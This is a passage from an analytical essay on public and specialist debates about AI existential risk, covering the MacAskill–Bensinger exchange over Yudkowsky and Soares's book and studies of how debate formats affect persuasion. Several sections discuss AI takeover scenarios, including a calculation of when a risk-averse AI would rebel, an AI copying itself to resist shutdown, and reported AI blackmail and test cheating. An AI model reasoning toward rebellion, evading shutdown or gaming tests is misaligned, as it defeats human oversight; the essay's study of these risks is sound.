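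Newspapers reported the later dates in January 2026, but often inaccurately. The Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's story, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the Guardian and others had implied the group was once confident about 2027. Several had also exaggerated the change by comparing the year previously considered most likely with a date from the new model's median settings. Some attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo because the model's website displayed Lifland's by default.

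The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't published its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the story's foreword. The Independent made the mistake about medians even though it quoted a post on X in which Kokotajlo wrote, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

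In November the press reported forecasts moving the other way. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) wrote in Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Someone who read only the headlines would have seen a prediction of 2027, a retreat and then a return to 2027, though Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 when the story came out.

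## A book, a review on Twitter and a mistaken reply, 2025

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a Twitter review. In the autumn of 2025, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote a long reply that got several of MacAskill's views backwards. Bensinger thought MacAskill opposed government monitoring of computing power and wanted a race to superintelligence, but MacAskill held neither view. Such misreadings usually go unexplained, but Bensinger published a chat in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked him how he had made this one.

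### A book for people who skipped the forums

The book came out in September 2025. Its thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies train AIs without understanding what goes on inside them, so an AI's real aims will only partly match what its trainers wanted. In their view, a superintelligence would kill people as a side effect of pursuing those aims. The title leaves out the condition about current techniques, but Shlegeris (2025) notes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares often restate it in the text.

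Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates this thesis from two others in the book. One is that humanity may well build superintelligence with roughly modern methods. The other is that governments should take dramatic action to prevent this until better methods exist. A reader could accept the title and still reject the policy, for instance because they think no ban would hold.

Yudkowsky had already made much of this case in papers, on mailing lists and in forum posts where opponents could reply underneath. He and Soares wrote the book for people who had read none of that. Most chapters open with parables, and the middle part tells a story about an AI called Sable. Harms calls the book "101-level". He thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake, because nobody should become that confident about a controversial subject from a single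 book.

The book's longer arguments are in an online supplement, which is easier to correct than copies readers have already bought. One passage compared specialised AI chips with the processors in ordinary computers. A LessWrong commenter objected that the fair comparison was with consumer graphics cards, since a treaty would restrict those first. Someone who had helped write the passage defended the comparison, but said the text now had a clear footnote about where it came from.

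### What MacAskill objected to

MacAskill's review had more than 100,000 views on Twitter by the time Bensinger was answering comments about it. One of its main targets was the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. The book argued that natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people ended up loving ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from what evolution selected for. MacAskill answered that evolution wasn't trying to make creatures that would keep maximising their offspring in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas AI developers can try to do the equivalent by training and testing an AI in many different environments. He also thought that the badness of most possible goals proves little, just as the fact that most directions for firing a gun miss the target doesn't tell you how often somebody who is aiming will hit it.

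Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agreed that engineers have tools evolution lacked, but thought those tools would be too weak if companies were racing. He said the analogy with evolution supports a narrower point, that what training rewards and what a trained mind wants are connected in complicated ways. He argued that developers tend to patch symptoms, and that a patch that works in English may fail when the user switches to Portuguese. A commenter added that nobody can test an AI in the environment that matters most, where it really could take over.

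MacAskill also complained that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use AIs a little weaker than themselves to help align slightly stronger ones, then use those to help align the next. Bensinger replied with a story about a ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day to prevent a coup. The army eventually grows large enough for a coup anyway, and tests of the general's loyalty before that day may not predict what he does after it. On this view, AI becomes dangerous when it crosses a threshold, even if it gets there without a sudden leap. Bensinger also pointed to Paul Christiano's lost bet on the Mathematical Olympiad as a reason to doubt that progress will stay smooth.

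Bensinger added that Sable's story is itself one of gradual progress. The story models the AI's big improvement on OpenAI's o3, which had recently done surprisingly well on the ARC-AGI reasoning test, and he suggested the Riemann hypothesis as a good guess for the next step of that kind. He thought the field regularly takes steps of that size, and that from a certain point of view they add up to fairly smooth curves. AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis, so his guess was a good one, though a single proof can't show how smooth the curve is.

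Another objection was that an AI could have the wrong goals and still be safe. MacAskill thought an AI that wanted only paperclips might accept a salary rather than make a risky attempt to take over the world, if it were risk-averse. A risk-averse AI prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff.

For example, suppose the AI values resources by their square root. A salary of 10,000 units is worth 100 to it, control of the world (a million units) is worth 1,000, and a failed rebellion is worth nothing. It will rebel only if its chance of success is above 10 percent, whereas an AI that isn't risk-averse would rebel at anything above 1 percent. Bensinger objected that leaving people in charge is sometimes the riskier choice. If the AI has an 8 percent chance of success, rebelling is worth 80, so it will keep working only if it is at least 80 percent sure that people will pay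 it and won't replace it first.

Harms had believed that any imperfectly aligned AI with a real chance to take over would cause a catastrophe. MacAskill's review, which distinguished imperfect from catastrophic misalignment, persuaded him that an AI close to wanting people to correct it might be an exception. He said he was embarrassed not to have seen this.

On policy, Yudkowsky and Soares had written that it "must become illegal for AI companies to charge ahead" as they have been doing. MacAskill answered that such a ban was extremely unlikely and could do harm if governments handled it badly. If only the leading companies stopped, for instance, their competitors would catch up, and more companies would be in the race when work resumed. He also thought the proposal distracted from more practical "technical and governance agendas". Bensinger replied that calling an idea unlikely can make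 it so, and that anyone who would support a halt under certain conditions should say so loudly.

### The views Bensinger got wrong

Before answering these objections, Bensinger tried to work out what MacAskill must believe to make them. He used phrases such as "as far as I can tell", but still attributed a long list of definite positions to him. MacAskill went through the worst mistakes in a comment.

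| What Bensinger took MacAskill to believe | What MacAskill said |
|---|---|
| Governments should more or less "sit back and let it happen" | "I really don't think that!" |
| Government monitoring of computing power is a bad idea | He disagreed, because he wants society to have more options |
| The world should race to build superintelligence as fast as possible | Untrue: he had written about the need to slow the most dangerous phase |
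| AI that does AI research won't speed things up too much at first | He expected massive acceleration and considered it the key challenge |
| The people who build superintelligence will use its power wisely | He expected humanity to ruin the future even if alignment works |
| Humanity should put all its eggs in one basket | He thought the book came closer to this than he did |

MacAskill actually thought that the risk of an AI takeover was high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 percent, and that people should try many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow AI down. His own estimate was between 1 and 10 percent.

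MacAskill admitted that two of Bensinger's claims had a little truth in them. He expected AI research to accelerate less than some forecasters did. His best guess was that once AI fully automated the research, it would make three to five years of progress in one year, though he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger jump. Although he opposed racing, he was also undecided about the present pace of AI, and leaned slightly towards thinking that faster was better for now. He thought that if the jump started sooner, while computing power was scarcer, it would be more gradual and society would recognize the danger earlier.

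### How he got them wrong

Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had first suspected him of dishonesty or sloppy rhetoric, then realised that Bensinger was "genuinely confused". He asked about one sentence in the review, "I think the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important."

Bensinger said the line hadn't stood out to him. He had taken it mainly as a way for MacAskill to distance himself from people like Yann LeCun, so that his criticism of the book would carry more weight. He thought "enormously important" could politely describe a risk of 1 in 10,000.

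That reading makes some sense, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 deaths on average, which most people would call enormously important. But MacAskill's estimate was 100 to 1,000 times higher, and Bensinger could hardly have missed it if the review had said "1 to 10 percent".

Bensinger also had an outdated picture of MacAskill, still partly associating him with an earlier MacAskill who was mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes and wanted to nudge society slowly in better directions. MacAskill asked which version of him that was, since his first book had already listed preventing such catastrophes as a top priority. But the impression had some basis. A critic of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* had complained that it underestimated the risk of an AI takeover and didn't make his priorities clear.

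Shlegeris thought a third cause was common at MIRI. He said that when somebody says an argument for disaster ignores some consideration, people there tend to hear a guarantee that everything will be fine. If Ben argues that a bridge will certainly collapse and Ana points out that he forgot about the new cables, she has said only that he hasn't proved his case, and she may still refuse to drive across.

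MacAskill had room for a detailed review and Bensinger had no length limit, so the length of a tweet doesn't explain much here. Bensinger also had help from colleagues. Harms read a draft and noticed that it didn't seem to match the review, but he assumed Bensinger knew something more about MacAskill's views. He warned that readers might think MIRI was attacking a straw man, but didn't press the point. Unlike Holden Karnofsky in 2012 and titotal in 2025, Bensinger didn't show his draft to the person he was criticising. MacAskill could have quickly corrected the claim about monitoring, but Bensinger learned of the mistake only after he had published.

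When Oliver Habryka suggested in the comments that Bensinger had misunderstood, Bensinger added a note at the top of the post, apologizing in case Habryka was right. He later added a second note pointing to MacAskill's answer. The false claims are still in the text, below both notes. Bensinger had also made some of these claims on Twitter, where another researcher answered "Citation needed?" and then copied his reply to LessWrong.

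### Was the review misleading?

Bensinger accepted that he should have asked MacAskill to choose between specific positions instead of guessing his position. But he still thought the review was "cagey or spin-y", and that MacAskill could easily have prevented the misunderstanding. He thought hardly any reader would guess that MacAskill considered AI companies reckless or might support a slowdown. He also found it funny how little people cared that MacAskill had misdescribed MIRI, by Bensinger's count in "a dozen different ways".

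Some of this was fair. The sentence from the book that MacAskill rejected was broad enough to cover nearly any limit on AI companies. Habryka thought that, taken literally, MacAskill's answer implied "a kind of crazy worldview", though he was sure MacAskill hadn't meant it. He guessed that MacAskill was objecting to a crude worldwide ban on owning more than eight graphics chips. Another commenter pointed out that such a ban was a straw man too. The book suggests eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 as a possible threshold for international monitoring. Nvidia's H100s cost about $30,000 each, or roughly $240,000 for eight, so the threshold wouldn't affect somebody with a gaming computer.

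Shlegeris disagreed that the review was misleading. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to centre the strongest claim, that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. MacAskill was therefore entitled to answer that claim rather than the weaker ones they could have emphasised. Shlegeris also thought MIRI's staff too often respond to what they suspect a criticism is meant to signal, and would usually do better to respond to its literal content. Bensinger replied that a critic writing for 100,000 people on Twitter should also mention the important points of agreement, because those readers have less background than LessWrong's.

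MacAskill agreed that he had worded the passage on regulation badly, and had some sympathy for the complaint that he hadn't sounded alarmed enough. Bensinger had said he would have felt "dramatically more positive" about the review if it had included one sentence from another commenter, about how valuable it will be to have the option of slowing AI down. MacAskill quoted that sentence and said he was happy to endorse it. He also explained why the book's message worried him. He had once tried to persuade someone who was rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety, but the person wouldn't listen because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea.

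It is less clear that MacAskill misdescribed the book's position on gradual progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sided with Bensinger and wrote that the authors explicitly don't rely on a sudden jump. Clara Collier had made a complaint similar to MacAskill's in *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine, and used the word "FOOM", which suggests an almost instant explosion of intelligence. After Harms criticised this in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she admitted in the comments that she had picked "the most extreme formulation", which wasn't accurate. But she still thought the authors' scenario makes no sense without a fairly radical jump. That is an objection to their reasoning, and they can't answer it just by saying that they never assumed one. Reviewers could avoid this confusion by saying whether they mean that the authors believe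 in a sudden jump or that their argument needs one.

### Asking a model whether a summary is fair

Shlegeris had also shown the dispute to AI models. Judging only by the review, they found Bensinger's summary inaccurate and unfair, and Claude's impression was basically the same as Shlegeris's. This check mattered because Shlegeris had talked to MacAskill about AI and might have been reading those conversations into the review. He suggested that Bensinger use it in future.

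Asking a model to compare a summary with its source seems sensible, since it takes seconds and the model has no colleagues it might offend. But the check is less independent than it looks, because the model was probably trained on other work by a well-known author. One disputed summary is also weak evidence of how often models get such judgements right.

A model can also check a paraphrase only against what somebody wrote. Habryka argued that MacAskill's literal words on regulation did imply something extreme, but that MacAskill didn't mean them. A checker that stuck closely to the text might therefore have approved part of Bensinger's mistake. Bensinger still expected most readers to come away with roughly the impression he had, and somebody would have to ask them to find out whether he was right.

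To keep his own biases out, MacAskill had GPT-5 Pro summarise the book from a PDF, then describe what readers would think it was about. Anyone with a copy can check the first summary, which mentions an "immediate, globally enforced halt". The second, which describes the book as a "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto, is a forecast of public opinion. Its usefulness is limited by the question MacAskill asked, as with Dylan Hadfield-Menell's appeal to Grok.

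Asking the author is usually better, but it can also fail. Harms asked when he replied to another reviewer of the book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had split the route to disaster into five stages and estimated the chance of escaping at each.

| Way to escape disaster | Chance, if the earlier ones fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds such an AI | 10% |
| Ordinary training aligns it | 70% |
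| Better alignment methods work | 70% |
| People see a near miss and shut AI down | 60% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. Harms paraphrased the stages, and the blogger confirmed that the paraphrase was accurate. Harms then criticized the second stage at length, partly because he doubted that companies would use RLHF (training on people's ratings of an AI's answers) to make a superintelligence. A reader pointed out that the blogger had probably used "RLHF" as shorthand for all the ordinary methods. Harms added a note saying that he should have checked, and that much of his section on that stage might fail.

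Neither man had thought to ask about a term they both used every day. It mattered because if the second stage offered no chance of escape, the risk would rise from 2.6 percent to 8.6 percent.

### "No standard argument to respond to"

Some critics say they can't describe the opposing view correctly because nobody has written it down in one place. In November 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, complained that there was "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). Barnett had already argued with MIRI in 2023 about what its older posts meant.

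Barnett and colleagues found the book hard to answer because it explains so much through parables and doesn't state its premises. In the chapter on why AIs will want strange things, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 about an imaginary company, but found effectively no research on real AIs. The online supplement does list real misbehaviour, such as blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues replied that people do all of these things, and that the list is therefore better evidence that AIs resemble humans than that they are alien.

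Their main charge was that nothing an AI does could count against the theory, because bad behaviour confirms it and an AI that behaves well may be pretending. They compared this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. This is a good objection to anyone who treats an AI's good behaviour as no evidence at all. The comparison is less convincing, because most people have eaten a colleague's baking many times without harm, whereas nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence does when it could take over.

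On the EA Forum, where Barnett and his colleagues' essay also appeared, a reader called Tristan replied that critics don't need a single text, since academics routinely read several and answer the best version of an argument. He and his friends had discussed the book and found many of the same flaws, but also ways to repair them. For example, he thought an AI could be dangerous without having alien preferences, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

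Another reader warned that there is "a fine line" between strengthening a view and inventing a new one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will have alien preferences, so an argument without that step isn't theirs. The reader is right about attribution, but this doesn't help Barnett and his colleagues much, because they set out to answer people who say their work will destroy the world, and some of those people don't rely on the book. Shlegeris and MacAskill both reject the book's near-certainty but still consider the risk serious.

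The book's defenders can also make it harder to criticise by relying on arguments that are hard to find in it. Mowshowitz thought one sceptic's objections were "well-answered by the book's underlying arguments", but conceded that readers might not easily find the answers in the book alone. Another reader searched the online supplement to the chapter on evolution for a reply to an old objection of Christiano's, that people who breed animals selectively do get roughly the traits they select for, and couldn't find one.

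## Experiments and counts that test the effect of format

The eight disputes suggest how venues might affect arguments, but they can't isolate a venue's effect. One problem is that the records are available because someone chose to save or publish them. Ben Pace copied the Facebook thread about the coffee robot, MIRI published its Discord logs, and a LessWrong user put Hadfield-Menell's tweets in order. People save arguments they find important or infuriating, so if two researchers settled a disagreement on Slack in ten minutes, probably nobody kept the log.

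Yudkowsky was also a participant or a target in most of the disputes, and Christiano, Karnofsky, Barnett and Chan each appear in more than one, so a habit of Yudkowsky's could easily be mistaken for a property of several venues. Other things also changed whenever the venue did. Between the blog debate of 2008 and the Discord debates of 2021, for example, Yudkowsky got new opponents and OpenAI released GPT-3.

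Yphtach Lelkes, who studies political communication, has the same worry about comparing large platforms. In *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, an Annenberg School for Communication news article about his research, he says that Facebook and Twitter have "too many other differences" for anyone to attribute a gap in civility to their character limits. Testing one feature requires changing it while keeping the rest of the platform the same. Twitter did roughly this on 7 November 2017, when it raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in most languages.

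### Longer tweets

The article describes a study by Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes (2019), *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, which analysed 358,242 replies to US politicians from January 2017 to March 2018. The researchers used software to label the replies for qualities such as abuse, justification and attempts to check facts, then looked for a change in the daily figures when Twitter doubled its character limit. Replies became more polite and constructive, and fewer were abusive, but they also showed less empathy and less respect for other people's views.

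The effects were small. *Twitter got somewhat more civil when tweets doubled in length*, published in Good Authority, reports an improvement of just over 1 percent of the average quality of a day's discussion. That may matter across millions of tweets, but nobody could detect it by reading eight disputes. The labels also leave out much of what matters in a technical argument. For example, a reply can be polite and link to a source but misdescribe the claim it answers.

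Gligorić, Anderson and West (2018), in *How Constraints Affect Content*, tested how cutting a tweet to fit a length limit affects its wording. Before Twitter raised its 140-character limit, people who wrote tweets of 136 to 140 characters had probably cut them to fit. Afterwards, tweets of that length were well under the limit. They compared the two groups, matching tweets first by author and then by hashtag. As a check, they did the same for tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which fitted easily under both limits.

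| Tweets compared | Retweeted at least once under the old limit | Under the new limit | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136–140 characters, same authors | 21.61% | 20.38% | Old limit 6.0% higher |
| 136–140 characters, same hashtags | 28.78% | 29.94% | Old limit 3.9% lower |
| 91–100 characters, same authors | 19.10% | 18.72% | Old limit 2.0% higher |

They cautiously concluded that the tight limit had slightly improved tweets. The evidence for this is weak, because the two ways of matching give opposite results and a third of the gain also appears in tweets that didn't need shortening. The effect on style is clearer. Tweets shortened to fit the limit had more abbreviations and contractions and fewer uses of "the". These changes would hardly bother a specialist.

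Their later experiment is more worrying for anyone who cares about precision, because people expected shortened tweets to get more retweets. For *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media*, Gligorić, Anderson and West (2019) took 60 tweets of exactly 250 characters and paid people to shorten each one to nine different lengths without losing important information. Other workers answered comprehension questions to check that the meaning had survived. A further group compared versions in pairs and guessed which would get more retweets, with 50 votes per pair and 27,000 in total. Versions that were 10 to 20 percent shorter did best, and shortening still helped on average up to a cut of 30 to 40 percent.

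The people who shortened the tweets tended to keep verbs and negations and to drop articles and adverbs. Hedges such as "probably", "usually" and "roughly" are adverbs. If a researcher writes "this off switch will probably fail" and an editor cuts "probably", the claim becomes much stronger. Three questions about a tweet's main points might not catch this, and raters guessing at popularity may well prefer the bolder version. The experiment didn't test technical claims, but it suggests how a short limit could produce misattributions even when nobody means to exaggerate.

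A longer limit doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to cut. Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues (2022) followed a 1 percent sample of tweets until October 2019 in *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change*. Twitter had chosen 280 characters because its engineers estimated that hardly any tweets would need more. They seemed right at first, but users then began to fill the new space and condense their sentences to fit again, though less than before. Studies that stop a few months after a change can miss such adjustments.

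Longer length limits may also mostly benefit people who already post a lot. *Too Long, Didn't Read?* reports that when a large Chinese microblog extended its limit in stages, posts got more likes and users posted more often, but the whole increase came from users who were already active. Specialist forums might work the same way, since writing a 10,000-word essay takes spare time even where the forum allows it. Readers also sometimes stop before an exchange ends. Habryka's largest concession to Hadfield-Menell appeared in full on Twitter, but Hadfield-Menell had stopped reading by then.

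### Who changes a poster's mind on Reddit?

Unlike the Twitter studies, Reddit's forum r/ChangeMyView records whether anybody was persuaded. A user posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning and invites people to argue against it. If a reply changes the user's view, they award it a delta (Δ) and explain why.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) covers more than 20,000 of these discussions, with about 1.26 million posts and replies, from January 2013 to August 2015. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The pattern held among people posting on the forum for the first time, so experienced debaters arriving early doesn't fully explain it.

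Some back-and-forth with the poster was associated with success, but long exchanges almost always failed. About 1 in 3,000 challengers who replied five times in one exchange succeeded, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times did. With a sample of only 129, the real success rate could still be about 2 percent, but the result for five replies suggests that it is much lower.

Posters were more likely to change their minds when more people challenged them, with diminishing returns. Within a single branch of the discussion, however, one challenger did better than several, even with the same number of replies. Critics may get in one another's way, or a weak opening argument may attract more people who want to fix it. If the first explanation is right, the nine branches of the Twitter argument about CIRL were a poor way to persuade people.

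Tan and his co-authors don't claim that any of these patterns is causal. The finding about long exchanges is especially easy to misread because someone who is persuaded by the second reply stops arguing, so the exchanges that reach a sixth reply are mostly the hard ones. Persuasion could therefore be rarer in long exchanges even if their length had no effect.

Wording mattered too. Given two similar replies to the same post, a program that compared each reply's language with the post's could pick the successful one 65 percent of the time, when guessing would get 50 percent. Successful replies tended to use different words from the post, which might mean they brought in something new. Replies also did better if they included links and avoided intense language. Software was not much good at predicting from a post alone whether the poster would change their mind, and in a small test people did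 no better than chance.

ChangeMyView is also a favourable place to look for changes of mind, since its users have agreed in advance that they may be wrong. They argue about topics such as speed limits, whereas an alignment researcher may have spent ten years on the view under attack and be known for it among employers and funders. Changing that researcher's mind probably takes more than four replies. Alex Turner gave up his picture of alignment after two weeks of mostly written exchanges, and a study that counted only changes of mind within five rounds would have missed his.

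Researchers are still using Tan's data. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals, modifications, and concessions, in which a poster grants a good point but keeps their view. Deltas don't separate the three. The distinction would be useful in AI safety, where Hibbard's 2012 note was a reversal and most of the other changes were modifications or concessions. *ARGUS* (2026) uses the same discussions to study storytelling and persuasion. Because the discussions end in 2015, neither paper can show whether people on Reddit have since become easier or harder to persuade.

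### Eight weeks of structured argument

None of these studies involved specialists arguing about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute came much closer in April and May 2023, when it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree investigate their disagreement together. It recruited 22 people with very different estimates of the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, and the other two were domain experts. All 11 concerned participants were domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

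Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 percent to 20 percent, which left the concerned group's estimate about 170 times as high as the sceptics'.

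Even the five-point drop was due at least partly to outside events rather than the format. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk that spring, after GPT-4 came out.

Each group in the collaboration could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in surveys afterwards. This didn't happen in many of the eight disputes. Hanson failed to summarise Yudkowsky's arguments well in 2008, and Bensinger failed to do so with MacAskill's in 2025. So people can represent each other's arguments correctly when they have enough time and a reason to get them right, but this doesn't necessarily lead to agreement.

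The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change the forecasts as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find by then that an AI could operate autonomously, which included resisting attempts to shut it down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

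Arithmetic shows why good cruxes are hard to find. Suppose Ana puts the risk at 25 percent and Ben puts it at 1 percent, and both say how they would react to a test of some future AI.

| | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| If the AI passes the test | 40% | 5.5% | 34.5 |
| If it fails | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 |

Ana thinks the AI has a 50 percent chance of passing, and Ben thinks it has a 10 percent chance. Their forecasts are consistent, since 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 and 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. If the true chance is 30 percent, the expected gap between their forecasts after the test is 0.3 × 34.5 + 0.7 × 9.5 = 17, compared with 24 before it.

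This works only because Ana and Ben disagree about the test. A consistent forecaster expects their future forecast to equal their present one on average, so if both gave the AI the same chance of passing, they would expect to remain at least 24 points apart on average. So two people with similar expectations for the next few years can't expect their forecasts to converge in that time. Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into a similar difficulty before they settled for a bet on the Mathematical Olympiad.

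Most of the disagreement in the study was of this persistent kind. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind what happened to large mammals on most continents after people arrived. The groups were much closer in their forecasts for a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that time was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent.

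One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. After 2012, Karnofsky similarly paid more attention to what experts thought of the argument than to the argument itself.

Readers still found unclear terms in a project designed to remove them. One asked whether an AI that resisted being shut down would only have to rent servers from several companies and restart itself when one copy disappeared, or would have to break into secure computing centres, which is far harder. Another said the focus on extinction confused him, because he thought extinction about five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. The study defined catastrophe precisely, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for a million years. That definition excluded a world that AI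 permanently controlled but where billions of people lived comfortably.

The result applies to alignment arguments better than anything from Twitter or Reddit, but it doesn't show that structure is useless, because the project had no comparison group of sceptics and worriers who spent the same eight weeks on a forum. Most of the sceptics were professional generalists, so the results may differ for two alignment researchers who disagree about a technical point. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the journal version, describes the project as exploring "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

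Scientists who can run an experiment together seem to do better. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mainly in the social sciences, for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. One respondent wrote that people don't change their minds much but become slightly more open.

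These figures probably overstate the method's success. The researchers contacted 87 people, and nobody from an abandoned collaboration replied. Tetlock, who also worked on the AI study, has long promoted the method. Still, the scholars described a benefit that AI safety could use. Opponents had to agree on definitions and measurements before they saw any results, which took a lot of time at the start but made the later debates more thoughtful. If Apple's researchers had designed their River Crossing test with a critic, they would have specified the boat's capacity.

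### The Munk Debate's missing votes

On 22 June 2023, a month after the institute's project ended, a public debate in Toronto took up the same argument in a much shorter format. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The audience voted before and after the debate. At the start, 67 percent agreed with the motion, and 92 percent said they were willing to change their minds.

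The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. Nobody has said how many people answered. One audience member recalled that the voting page wouldn't load and advised against taking the result seriously.

Reports of the audience vote differ. Munk Debates (2023), the organiser, reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The blog Global Nerdy gave LeCun and Mitchell a gain of 4 percent. A viewer of the video reported a final vote of 61 to 39, a gain of 6 points.

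People on the EA Forum disagreed about what the shift meant. Some thought Bengio and Tegmark had lost and needed to communicate better. Others pointed out that the side with more supporters has more of them to lose. If the audience starts out split 67 to 33 and the same fraction *x* of each side switches, 67*x* percent of the audience leaves the majority and 33*x* percent joins it, so the majority shrinks by 34*x* percentage points even if both sides argue equally well.

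| Reported gain for LeCun and Mitchell | Fraction of each side that would have to switch |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 9% |
| 4 points | 12% |
| 6 points | 18% |

On this explanation, between 9 and 18 percent of the audience changed their minds and most of the changes cancelled out, so the claim that "only 3 percent changed their opinions" could be a serious underestimate. But the same three-point change in the totals could also come from a few people who all moved in one direction, or from supporters of the motion who didn't open the email. To find out which happened, the organisers would have to match each person's two votes.

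A vote also doesn't show which argument worked, or which side the voter thought argued better. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, one viewer thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mostly because he already knew and agreed with their points.

The motion was vague too. A person who thinks the risk is 1 percent could reasonably vote either way, and one of the institute's sceptics said that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk". Like LessWrong's agreement votes, the audience's votes combined reactions to several claims into one number. The debate provides little evidence about how the format affects specialists, since nobody recorded whether the four speakers had changed their own views.

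### What the audience has heard of

Some arguments fail because one side doesn't know the other's vocabulary. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the subject of the Facebook argument between LeCun and Russell. The experts least concerned about AI were also the least familiar with such concepts, although 78 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

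This survey is more relevant to technical argument than the Munk vote, because the respondents worked on AI. A writer on the Alignment Forum can use the term without explaining it, but an author who wants to reach AI experts in general should assume that four out of five don't know it. The survey doesn't show that learning the term would worry them, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. LeCun also knew the argument well and rejected it.

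In a 2024 study of AI safety's culture, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Someone who learns the field's vocabulary on a forum may then get career advice from people they met there and enter a contest that the same community judges. This could explain why an outsider's objection seems ignorant to insiders even when it is sound. But the study had no second community for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the forum from the effect of the beliefs that brought people there.

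Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe a similar gap between researchers who work on AI's present harms and those who work on alignment. The two groups come from different disciplines and in many cases have hardly interacted, which makes it easier for them to talk past each other. Bristow et al. think one of the main real disagreements is over how likely an uncontrollable AI is, and that this affects many later disagreements, including whether people trust each other's motives. The essay suggests hypotheses but has no measurements to test them.

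### Counting tweets and papers

Using a larger set of records might avoid reliance on a few famous arguments. One exploratory project collected about 400,000 tweets from roughly 740 influential accounts that discuss AI. Its makers used a model to sort the account holders into five camps, from people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to people who doubt that language models will lead to it. They extracted the main topics of disagreement, such as the pace of progress and how hard alignment is, from a separate, hand-picked set of long essays.

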